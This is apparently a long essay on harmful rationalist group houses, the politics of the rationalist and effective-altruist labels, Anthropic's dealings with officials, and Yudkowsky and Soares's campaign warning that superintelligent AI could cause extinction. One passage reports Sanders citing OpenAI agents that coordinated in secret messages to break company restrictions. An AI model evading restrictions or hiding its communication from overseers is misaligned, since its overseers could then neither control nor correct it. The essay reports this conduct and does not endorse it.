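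The promise appeals most to people with severe problems. Many members of the harmful groups were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or barely able to pay Bay Area rents. Transgender people, whose families often cut them off, were especially likely to join. People with nowhere else to live are easier to mistreat and less able to leave.

Brennan saw that vulnerability could not be the whole explanation. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned, got better, and now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities. He had the same beliefs and many of the same troubles as people who came to harm elsewhere, but his housemates helped him acquire ordinary skills.

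Most interviewees insisted that beliefs had caused the harm. At Leverage, people practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to tell the truth and then saying what they "really" believed. Someone briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them and break up. "Demons" began as a metaphor for moods and ideas that pass between people without their noticing, but many researchers eventually took the occult literally.

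Brennan attributes the Zizians' alleged violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, from which they learned always to escalate when threatened. A related idea is reasonable, that nobody gains by trying to blackmail a woman who is known never to pay. But this only works on people who know her policy, so the theory cannot deter a landlord or police officer who has never heard of it. Brennan admits that any account of the group is speculative, since it has no former members to ask. The best evidence that its ideas mattered is that Snyder, who is accused of killing Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she could hardly have worn him down with isolation or lack of sleep.

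Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", a readiness to break with convention. Both habits make a mistaken theory more dangerous. Brennan also credits them for the community's early alarm about covid and AI, and does not want rationalists to give them up.

Brennan had no such reservations about criticising long, tense conversations about group members' feelings. Asked about daily life, a person from one harmful group recalled ten-hour discussions of whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to betray one's comrades. People from healthier groups remembered learning to drive, writing LessWrong posts and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Within Leverage, too, the team that worked on a cryptocurrency did better than those that spent their days examining one another. A closed group discussing its members' motives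 can agree on almost anything because it has no outside check like the one a programmer gets when her code doesn't run.

Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction but lacks the skills to help prevent it may join any project that seems useful, or spend years trying to overcome the depression that stands in the way. Isolation removed the remaining checks on a group's behaviour. Leverage provided many of its researchers with housing, meals, transport, therapy and friends, and its research groups kept secrets even from each other, so the sensible groups could not correct the rest. The leader of Black Lotus handled a follower's objections to his behaviour by consulting several other people and sending the one who agreed with him to talk to the follower.

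Much of this resembles Constantin's warning about asking one group to be both a home and a project with a mission. Brennan similarly advised readers to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and to have several friends who aren't rationalists. They also suggested that rationalists talk more about "ethical injunctions", things a person should not do, such as murder, even when she has a very good argument for doing them.

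### Are there really so many?

The title of Brennan's article assumes that rationalists produce an unusual number of cults. One interviewee doubted this and thought rationalists were only dysfunctional in more interesting ways than other people. Abuse and even murder are common enough elsewhere, but a killing with a philosophical justification gets more attention. Brennan allowed that the interviewee might be right.

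Testing the claim would require a count of harmful groups, the size of the community, and the same two figures for similar people elsewhere. Brennan gives a rough count of six harmful groups. If there are 3,000 rationalists, roughly the number who answered the LessWrong census in the year with the most responses, that is one group for every 500 people. If there are 10,000, it is one for every 1,700. Neither figure means much without a comparison, and nobody has counted the harmful groups among Bay Area startups, meditation centres or student churches by the same standard. Rationalists also write constantly about their own lives, so their failures are easier to find than those of a yoga studio.

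The killings are easier to count. Americans commit roughly five or six homicides a year per 100,000 people, so 10,000 people with the average rate would commit about two in four years. Prosecutors blame Zizians for the deaths of Lind, Maland and both Zajkos. Four deaths are probably far more than expected from a community with many programmers and graduate students, who rarely commit homicide. But all four cases involve one tiny group that had already turned against the community, so they are a poor guide to the risk of joining a rationalist reading group.

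The interviews can't show how often rationalist groups go wrong either, because Brennan chose people who had been near a group that did, apart from a few from houses like Benton. They are useful for learning how such groups fail. The evidence supports the narrower claim that several of these groups went wrong in similar ways and that rationalist ideas made some of them worse.

### Keeping the name

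Critics of the name in this period objected mainly that it was inaccurate. Constantin thought it misdescribed a community whose real strength was kindness to outcasts. A LessWrong user writing after the start of the pandemic credited the site with useful information about covid, but objected to identifying "rationality" with one set of people who read each other's blogs. Both still wrote about the community as "we" or "our". Neither gave abuse or violence as the reason, and Constantin's essay came out years before the killings.

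People disgusted by the events of 2021 or 2025 may have stopped using the word "rationalist" without saying so publicly, so public statements probably make the name look more durable than it is.

Even so, several people began calling themselves rationalists in 2025, the year the Zizians became famous. Aaronson, a well-known professor with plenty of status, had concluded after the Times article that he would probably never join, but that year he visited the LessOnline festival and then published *Guess I'm a Rationalist Now*. *i am a rationalist* explains that its writer accepted the name late that year, partly because of a rise in status.

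Brennan kept the name for more personal reasons. "I myself am a rationalist", they wrote, and they said their interviewees included former partners and the father of their child's best friend. Dropping the word would not have changed those relationships, and it might have made the article harder to write, because the community is often hostile to outsiders and Brennan credited the interviewees' honesty to their own closeness to it. Being known as a rationalist helped with this article, but it also gives sceptical readers some reason to wonder whether Brennan went easy on friends.

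## AI laboratories and government: holding the ideas without the name

Brennan's ties to the rationalists made it easier to write about them. Similar ties can be awkward for someone who runs an AI company or wants a government job, because a rival, a journalist or a hostile official can cite them as a reason for distrust. In most of the documented cases, though, the disputed label is "effective altruist", so they are only indirect evidence about "rationalist".

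### Anthropic's distance from effective altruism

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in 2021. Dario Amodei became its chief executive and his sister Daniela its president. When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in March 2025, she said she was "not the expert", didn't identify with the terminology, and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was not "a theme of the organization".

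Many effective altruists found this absurd. A month earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had joined Anthropic to work on safety. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then helped build Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders. The couple's 2017 wedding website described them both as excited about effective altruism. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and had once shared a house with Karnofsky. Askell was the 67th, and her former husband, the philosopher William MacAskill, co-founded the movement.

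Anthropic also had financial and legal ties to effective altruism. Its early investors included Bankman-Fried and two other major EA donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. In 2025 the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on a trust with considerable power over the company. People also kept moving between EA organizations and Anthropic. Later that year the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's character.

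Daniela Amodei's claim not to be an expert is the most misleading of her three statements, because she used it to avoid a question she could have answered better than almost anyone. The other two are much easier to defend. Only she knows what she identifies with, and people do leave movements. Whether a term is outdated is a matter of opinion. Askell's answer, read alone, could suggest that effective altruists were no more common at Anthropic than at any other technology company.

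An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist agreed that the quotations were misleading. The employee thought effective altruism influenced the company far more than almost any other large firm, though far less than it influenced EA organisations, but sympathised with executives whose interviewers search their old statements for anything damning. Others thought it was unfair to cite a wedding website. One person who hires for EA organisations said that several good candidates had turned down leadership jobs because they didn't want forum users scrutinising their private lives.

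The company's later answer was more candid. anormative, an EA Forum user, noticed Daniela Amodei's comment to Time magazine that some people overlap with a political ideology without having a political affiliation, and that this was closer to how she thought about effective altruism. Another user replied that only the public relations had changed, not her position. Even so, she had now admitted that she shares some of the movement's ideas.

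Time suggested that she was cautious because Bankman-Fried's fraud had made the label a "lightning rod". That is probably right, particularly for a company he had invested in, but neither Amodei nor Askell gave the label's reputation as her reason. Some people in similar jobs kept the name. Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, responded to the argument about "EA adjacency" by saying publicly that he still considered himself an effective altruist.

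Some rationalists complain instead that Anthropic distances itself from the ideas as well as the name. In 2026 one LessWrong user objected that Anthropic's advertising presented it as a normal company that takes responsibility seriously, and that Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* caricatured Yudkowsky's view of the danger. If that is their complaint, a more honest answer about effective altruism would not satisfy them.

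### What officials did with the label

By the autumn of 2025, Anthropic was quarrelling with the Trump administration over regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had repeatedly opposed a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws, and that it was the only major AI lab to support a California law requiring more transparency from leading developers. That November David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) summarised his theory as one of a billion-dollar plot by a shadow network of effective altruists.

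The dispute became much more serious on 27 February 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and forbid military contractors to do business with it. In his post, which Peacock (2026) copied for effective altruists to read in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, Hegseth accused the company of trying to strong-arm the military while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". The Pentagon formally told Congress of its decision the following week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

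The label probably had little to do with that decision. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), months of negotiations had failed because the company wanted two exceptions to the military's use of Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. A supplier with no ties to effective altruism could have provoked him by refusing the same uses. Officials also used other insults. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that the Pentagon's top research official called Dario Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex".

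Still, Hegseth evidently expected the words "effective altruism" to make Anthropic look worse, and he used them despite Daniela Amodei's disclaimer a year earlier. His attack also prompted at least one EA Forum user to write that they had never been prouder to belong to the movement. Another user pointed out that Anthropic had just suffered a major loss.

Sacks and Hegseth both criticised effective altruism rather than rationalism. An official who wants to discredit a company needs a word his audience will recognise, and Bankman-Fried's trial had made effective altruism notorious. The rationalists may have escaped criticism mainly because fewer people had heard of them, so the lack of official attacks on their name doesn't show that officials think well of it.

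### Two government appointments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards. In late 2023 the Commerce Department created an AI Safety Institute there. One candidate for a senior post was Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

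In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign if Christiano got the job. Its two anonymous sources said that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had directly ordered his appointment, and one said that officials had secretly rushed him through the hiring process. Staff reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future should be a priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity.

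Nobody at NIST made the threat publicly, and some EA Forum readers doubted that the sources worked there. The next month, Raimondo appointed Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* exaggerated his new job, since the institute already had a director, Elizabeth Kelly. The Ars Technica article it excerpted described the staff opposition as a rumour. Raimondo defended her appointees as "the best in their fields".

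Some of the concern was about the work itself and could have applied to a candidate with no ties to effective altruism. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which President Biden had told the institute to study. But Kaushik understood why scientists used to careful measurement might worry about testing models for hypothetical dangers.

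Christiano had written on LessWrong for years, but VentureBeat didn't mention it. He got the job even though, if the report was accurate, his association with effective altruism made some colleagues trust him less before he arrived.

Two years later, Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, did lose a government job. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the AI Safety Institute's successor. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. According to *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a Washington Post report, Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at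 Anthropic.

In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the Commerce Secretary that the centre still had no permanent leader, since Fall had resigned in July after three months. He wrote that many people blamed Burns's removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Anthropic's reputation for effective altruism may have added to that hostility, but the fight over surveillance and weapons was enough to explain it. Burns could have chosen not to call himself an effective altruist or a rationalist, but he could hardly have concealed that he had worked at Anthropic.

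### Reasons to keep a distance

Officials have little time to investigate strangers, so they often judge them by their associates. One LessWrong user gave a rare example involving rationalists. The user knew of someone with enormous cultural influence who had been interested in rationalism but stopped looking into it after a researcher at Google told them that the movement was associated with the alt-right.

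The story is anonymous and second-hand, and the user thought the researcher was mistaken. It still comes closer than anything Hegseth wrote to showing that an association with the rationalists drove away a sympathetic listener. A policy adviser who did not mention the rationalists might have kept that person's attention long enough to explain an argument about AI.

A label can also give a stranger the wrong idea. One effective altruist compared the problem to telling someone who has only met Mormons that you are a Christian. If you were a liberal Episcopalian, this would be true, but the listener would form false beliefs about how you live and worship. Similarly, a researcher who gives a tenth of her income to malaria charities may not want to explain why she has little in common with Bankman-Fried.

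Many technical arguments don't depend on who makes them. If a researcher finds that a model gives useful instructions for making a dangerous virus, another laboratory can repeat the test, and a legislator doesn't need to know whether either team reads rationalist blogs. But a forecast that AI will probably kill everyone within 20 years can't be tested this way. Listeners have to rely more on the forecaster's judgement, so it is reasonable to ask where the forecaster learned to think about the subject.

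### Reasons to acknowledge the ties

Denying a connection to a label is riskier than keeping quiet about it. A journalist who finds an adviser's old LessWrong posts has a minor story if she has never mentioned the rationalists. But if she has told a committee that she barely knows them, the posts make her look dishonest, and the committee may start to doubt her technical claims too. Daniela Amodei's critics made much the same argument about Anthropic, and several said the interview had made them trust the company less on matters unrelated to effective altruism.

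People who drop the name to avoid embarrassment can also damage it for those who keep it. Suppose 100 people use a label and one of them commits a famous fraud. If 80 of the others quietly drop it, the fraudster becomes one of 20, although nobody has behaved any worse. Most outsiders will never know either number and will judge the label by the few people they have heard of, so it matters most whether well-known people keep it.

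The public also has reason to care about these ties because of the money involved. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and some of it could go to EA causes. In 2025 one EA Forum user guessed that people aligned with the movement held Anthropic shares worth at least $5 billion. Another concluded that effective altruists now had a conflict of interest when they recommended AI policies, since a rule that helped Anthropic could also bring money to the causes they supported. Legislators can discount such advice accordingly only if the advisers disclose the connection.

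### Gyges and the charge of concealment

In *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) turned this concern into an accusation against the whole field. Gyges argues that people in AI safety have worked for years to hide the field's origins because its centre is a sex cult started by Yudkowsky, a fan fiction author, and that everyone else in the field is, in effect, a smokescreen. According to the essay, people who took Bankman-Fried's money deny being effective altruists, effective altruists deny that their ideas about AI come from Yudkowsky, and people at the core of the movement call themselves "rationalist adjacent".

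Some of Gyges's factual claims hold up well. Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to their first major investor, as Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* also recounts, and Sam Altman has publicly credited Yudkowsky with a role in OpenAI's founding. An earlier version of the essay, posted as a thread in September (Gyges 2026), shows that the blog of Yudkowsky's institute called Dario Amodei a member of the EA community in 2013. The Wired interview shows that at least some of the evasiveness is real.

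Other claims are inferences, and Gyges has changed one of them. In the thread, Gyges called it unlikely that a January 2015 conference attended by both Yudkowsky and Elon Musk had led Musk to co-found OpenAI that December. By October, Gyges had added a second event that both men attended and concluded that Yudkowsky and effective altruism probably played a critical role. The two men had chances to talk at these events, but Altman's testimony is much better evidence of influence.

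The "smokescreen" is a weaker inference because it is a claim about the motives of thousands of people. An official who tests whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon is working on a problem that would exist even if Yudkowsky had never written anything. Some people in AI safety have surely hidden his influence on them, but others agree with him on a few points, or came to the subject another way and have nothing to hide.

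Gyges supports the insult "sex cult" partly with a post by Roon, an OpenAI employee, who used the phrase to explain why people at AI companies don't take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously. In the same exchange, Roon called Yudkowsky "a good man" and one of the most powerful philosophers of the century. Brennan found that a few small rationalist groups have harmed their members, but that doesn't make the field of AI safety a cult. By Gyges's own account, the people in question constantly post about their sex lives, which suggests they aren't hiding them.

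In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) makes a more careful case for openness. The essay appeared in the same week as Gyges's thread, shortly after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a public argument about extinction. Duncan points out that people from the rationalist community work at AI laboratories, safety institutes and the foundations that fund the field, and are now asking the public to trust them about humanity's future. He thinks the public therefore needs to know who they are.

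This is reasonable even for someone who agrees with their warnings. If ten researchers say that AI could kill everyone, their agreement is weaker evidence when they all read the same essays in their twenties and share the same friends, because one mistake in the essays could have misled them all. A listener who knows this history can avoid counting them as ten separate witnesses and can look for people who reached the same conclusion independently, but the history doesn't show whether the conclusion is true.

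### Reputation and plain speaking

Several rationalists have argued that their own side worries too much about appearances. Anna Salamon distinguished two ways of caring what others think in *"PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not*, published in February 2021, the same month as the Times article about Slate Star Codex. People who protect their reputation, or honour, keep to a fixed standard and want others to know it. Salamon's example was the Lannister family in *Game of Thrones*, who always pay their debts. People who manage public relations instead try to predict which words will upset somebody and avoid them. Because almost anything might upset somebody, they become fearful and say very little.

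By this standard, an executive could honourably decline to call herself an effective altruist, as long as she followed a rule such as "I don't mislead people about my connections". Under that rule, Daniela Amodei could have given her answer to Time but not her answer to Wired. Salamon noticed that people feel they need a consultant when they think about PR, but can usually work out for themselves what their honour requires.

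The LessWrong user who told the story about the Google researcher thought hiring PR people was the obvious solution, and complained that Salamon had never explained what was wrong with it. Another reader accepted that the two approaches differ but was less sure that managing PR makes everybody afraid of imagined threats. A press officer can help an honest person avoid a misunderstanding. Salamon's distinction is most useful when someone is tempted to say something misleading, which a good press officer should advise against anyway. In an EA Forum comment, Salamon hoped for a community whose members "hold their heads up, say what they think is true", and look after the parts of their reputation they care about.

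In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, told people who work on AI policy that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who sounds ashamed of worrying about extinction teaches others to find it shameful. He described a dinner at which he had urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest answer was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

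Soares also disagreed with a friend about SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares had wanted it to discuss extinction openly and include much stronger rules. He argued that politicians had taken the bill for an attempt by big companies to keep out competitors, partly because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask only for annual reports. Soares admitted that the veto didn't show which of them was right, since both could explain it.

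His advice is about beliefs, and a policy adviser could follow all of it without mentioning the rationalists. But he wrote that people regularly dismissed it by calling him "just an idealistic rationalist" who loved truth too much to accept a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. They used the name to suggest that he was naive about politics, a much milder charge than belonging to a cult.

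Soares's best evidence was the response to a book he had written with Yudkowsky, which bluntly warns of extinction. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was surprised, but noted that bluntness might have failed in 2023 even if it worked in 2025. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately was yet willing to endorse it publicly.

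## Yudkowsky and Soares as public advocates

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which members of Congress praised only in private, came out on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote it, would find it harder than almost anyone to shed the rationalist association, because Yudkowsky is the community's founding writer and Soares runs Yudkowsky's institute. If the rationalist label seriously harms people who warn about AI, it should have harmed these two.

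Yudkowsky and Soares argue from how companies make AI. Engineers train a modern model rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software. The result is a network of hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can work out from those numbers what goals the model will pursue. Training favours models that pursue goals effectively, but it doesn't let engineers choose the goals precisely. They conclude that an AI far more capable than people would almost certainly pursue something other than human welfare, and that it would take the resources people need to live.

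Yudkowsky and Soares compare this conflict to a chess game against Stockfish, a program that no human can beat. A player can't predict Stockfish's moves but can safely predict that it will win. They want every country to stop large-scale work on general AI, perhaps with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

### Sales and reviews

The book reached number 8 on The New York Times's hardcover nonfiction list and number 7 on its combined print and e-book list, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These ranks don't show how many copies it sold. One reader of the post noticed that the book had few Amazon reviews and wondered what its place on the list meant. Another thought that bookshops consider the list when deciding what to stock.

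Rationalists worked hard to get the book onto the list, and MIRI (2026) told its supporters that it might never have made it without them. The book's rank therefore partly measures how well a small, committed group can organise, not only how many strangers wanted the book. Their association with rationalism clearly helped Yudkowsky and Soares here, since most first-time trade-book authors have no community ready to promote their work.

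MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* drew endorsements from well outside the rationalist community. Its endorsers include the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, the biologist George Church and the Nobel-winning economist Ben Bernanke. They also include Suzanne Spaulding, who used to run the US government's main cybersecurity agency, Jon Wolfsthal, who advised the Obama administration on nuclear security, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre. All six had reputations to protect and still let MIRI print their names beside Yudkowsky's, though praising the book doesn't mean they accept all of it.

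Of 17 reviews of the book, in outlets ranging from Kirkus Reviews to The Times Literary Supplement, eight were broadly favourable and nine were unconvinced or hostile. David Shariatmadari wrote in The Guardian that the book was "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and urged people to read it. In New Scientist, Jacob Aron found it extremely readable but thought its argument fatally flawed. Steven Levy of Wired thought its scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but admitted that he couldn't be sure. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that Yudkowsky and Soares were earnest and not grifters, but wrong.

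The 17 critics based their main verdicts on the evidence, the prose and the authors' manner, not on the authors' being rationalists, though some may also have described the rationalist community. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche came closest to calling the authors a cult when he compared the book to a Scientology manual.

Only one critic clearly held Yudkowsky's background against him. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) joked that a man who had influenced powerful people for two decades "through blogging and fanfiction" hardly needed to write a mainstream book. He concluded that the book was not serious and that Yudkowsky had made the world "cheaper, sillier, and more Online". His complaint is about a whole internet culture and does not depend on the word "rationalist".

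Clara Collier's review in Asterisk, the magazine that published Han and Brennan, shows a less obvious drawback of the association, which is that critics who had read the Sequences could judge Yudkowsky by them. Collier knew his and Soares's earlier work and thought the book less coherent. She also accused them of being "persistently unable to update their priors", which means failing to revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, and noted that a young Yudkowsky had warned against this.

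At least one writer treated Yudkowsky's influence on the rationalists as a credential. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says that most people who scream that the sky is falling can safely be ignored, but makes an exception for Yudkowsky, partly because of his influence on effective altruism and "the wider rationalist movement".

### A senator, a film and a round of interviews

Yudkowsky had already reached a mass audience with a 2023 article that was the most viewed page on Time's website for a week, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). In 2026 he and Soares reached people who were unlikely to read an essay about AI.

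On 4 March, Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video in which Yudkowsky appears. Sanders wrote that he had gone to Silicon Valley to ask "some of the leading AI experts" whether AI would become smarter than humans and endanger them. Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers had briefed him. A two-minute version of the nine-minute video went viral on Twitter. Gyges later wrote that Yudkowsky "is advising" Sanders on AI policy, which goes further than the briefing MIRI described.

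*The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher, opened in American cinemas later that month. Roher, who was expecting a baby with his wife, interviewed people with very different opinions, including Yudkowsky, to find out whether the future would be all right. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the film's makers counted about 80,000 tickets in the first ten days and said this beat what an average documentary earns in its whole run. MIRI, which had urged its supporters to buy tickets and rent whole cinemas, conceded that the film had not yet reached critical mass.

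Soares did most of the touring. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that on 21 March he spoke at a protest in San Francisco that drew about 200 people, while earlier American protests about AI safety had drawn closer to 25. He was also one of six panellists in a debate that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson hosted at the American Museum of Natural History. In the transcript on the museum's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* page, Soares says of his prediction, "I hope it's wrong", and Tyson replies that he hopes Soares has a little more than hope. Tyson closed the evening by endorsing a treaty banning superintelligence. This was a success for Soares, though Tyson may have leaned that way before the debate.

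He also spoke to Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet, and to a conservative American magazine. According to a post by the OpenAI employee roon, he appeared on right-wing commentator Tucker Carlson's show as well.

These hosts seldom used "rationalist" when they told their audiences who the guests were. Sanders called them experts. The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now* introduced Soares by his job and his book. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes him as one of the world's leading AI "doomers". A general audience can understand "doomer" at once, but they would need "rationalist" explained and would learn nothing about AI from it.

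The interviews also drew criticism. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport went through Yudkowsky's conversation with the journalist Ezra Klein point by point and found sloppy thinking and hyperbole. Yudkowsky had told Klein that people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants, and that a superintelligence might treat humans with the same indifference. Someone who finds this comparison too simple would object to it just as much if the speaker had no ties to LessWrong.

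### What happened in Congress

MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, but added that it remained to be seen how far this would lead to action. The clearest result so far is a bill to fund research on keeping AI under control. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up a copy of the book at a hearing in January 2026 and was soon promoting the bill.

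The Office of Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* says that the book's title sums up the risk and that Sherman developed the bill in consultation with Soares. Sherman did not have to mention Soares, and a politician who expected the connection to lose him votes would have left it out.

The bill would authorise research grants and create a programme at NIST, the standards agency where Christiano worked, to find ways to detect and prevent AI systems that form their own goals. Sherman proposes to start by spending "a few million" dollars and says in his announcement that any future pause in AI research is unlikely. He took Yudkowsky and Soares's warning seriously but did not adopt the worldwide halt they propose. MIRI welcomed the bill as a positive sign and repeated that countries need to act together.

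Sanders came much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the United States would seek international agreements to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He unveiled the bill on 23 September, the same day Fortune published *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

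Yudkowsky and Soares may have influenced this bill, since they had briefed Sanders months earlier and had been calling for a ban for years. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, doesn't mention either man. In it, Sanders based his argument on recent events, above all the discovery that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had gained access to the internet and coordinated in secret messages to break the company's restrictions. He also quoted promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology became too dangerous.

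Sanders also had other advisers. In April he brought American and Chinese researchers together for a panel on extinction. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) called it a rare cross-border discussion.

Sanders's earlier bill to stop the construction of data centres is even weaker evidence of Yudkowsky and Soares's influence. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it three weeks after he posted the video. But he had first called for such a moratorium in late 2025, according to an article in The Hill that prorevnews (2026) reposted. In the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Ocasio-Cortez listed surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills among her reasons, none of which comes from Yudkowsky.

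Sanders drew political criticism for his position. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the moratorium approach "idiocy", saying that China would simply move faster. The labour journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that the talk of extinction was "alienating among certain people on the labor left", many of whom think that companies exaggerate what AI can do. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) mocks his "descent into doomerism" and his association with "x-riskers", people who worry about existential risk. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that, on the Senate floor after the midterm elections, Sanders predicted that some people would call him an alarmist, a label that, like the others, refers to his beliefs about AI.

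### Roon, Altman and Thiel

People in the AI industry know more about the rationalists than most senators do, and some of them describe greater damage to Yudkowsky and Soares's credibility. On 13 September 2026, someone asked roon why executives and engineers so rarely answer the pair in public. In reply, roon blamed the community's "high horse" and its "sex cult", and wrote that "they don't know how hard they've made it to take them seriously". According to roon, Soares had looked at home on Carlson's show "as one among many crazies".

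Yet roon ranks Yudkowsky among the century's most powerful philosophers and takes what he says seriously, though to do so, roon says, "I have to psychologically tamp down my immune reaction."

These opinions are compatible because one is about how a group comes across and the other is about what its founder thinks. Roon was also already inclined to appreciate Yudkowsky's ideas. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution's *roon's Heroic Duty* discusses, roon endorsed a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI and called it a very low bar. Someone who already accepts that AI could kill everyone has a reason to consider the argument despite the sex and the condescension, while a colleague who thinks the idea is silly may never get as far as the argument.

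Roon's comment is some of the best evidence that the association makes people less willing to listen to Yudkowsky and Soares, because it comes from an admirer who works with the people they need to persuade. It is still one person's impression. Roon also blamed the community's behaviour and tone, so the same people would presumably provoke the same reaction under another name.

A simpler explanation for the industry's silence is that executives gain little from a public debate about whether their companies should be allowed to exist, whoever proposes it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio share many of Yudkowsky's concerns but not his social circle. If executives readily answer them in public while ignoring him, roon is probably right, but if they avoid all three, the rationalists' reputation explains much less of the silence.

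On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman publicly credited Yudkowsky with advancing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He posted that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI", had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable discussed the subject, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

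Altman was praising Yudkowsky for hastening AGI, which Yudkowsky thinks is about the worst thing a person could do. Altman explained that he considered it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, so in his view Yudkowsky had done the public a service. He posted this three months after the collapse of FTX, when many people were distancing themselves from effective altruism. He evidently didn't think that acknowledging a debt to the founder of LessWrong would embarrass OpenAI.

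Peter Thiel's opinion of Yudkowsky changed much more than Altman's did. Thiel once gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founders through him. By 2025 Thiel was giving private lectures about the Antichrist, and recordings of them reached the press. In one, he said a modern Antichrist might be someone who wants to stop science, like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

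Losing a billionaire patron this way is a serious setback, but the rationalist name can't explain it, because Yudkowsky led the same community when Thiel was funding his work. His advice then changed. He once hoped to build a safe superintelligence himself, but now wants nobody to build one, which conflicts with the interests of a technology investor.

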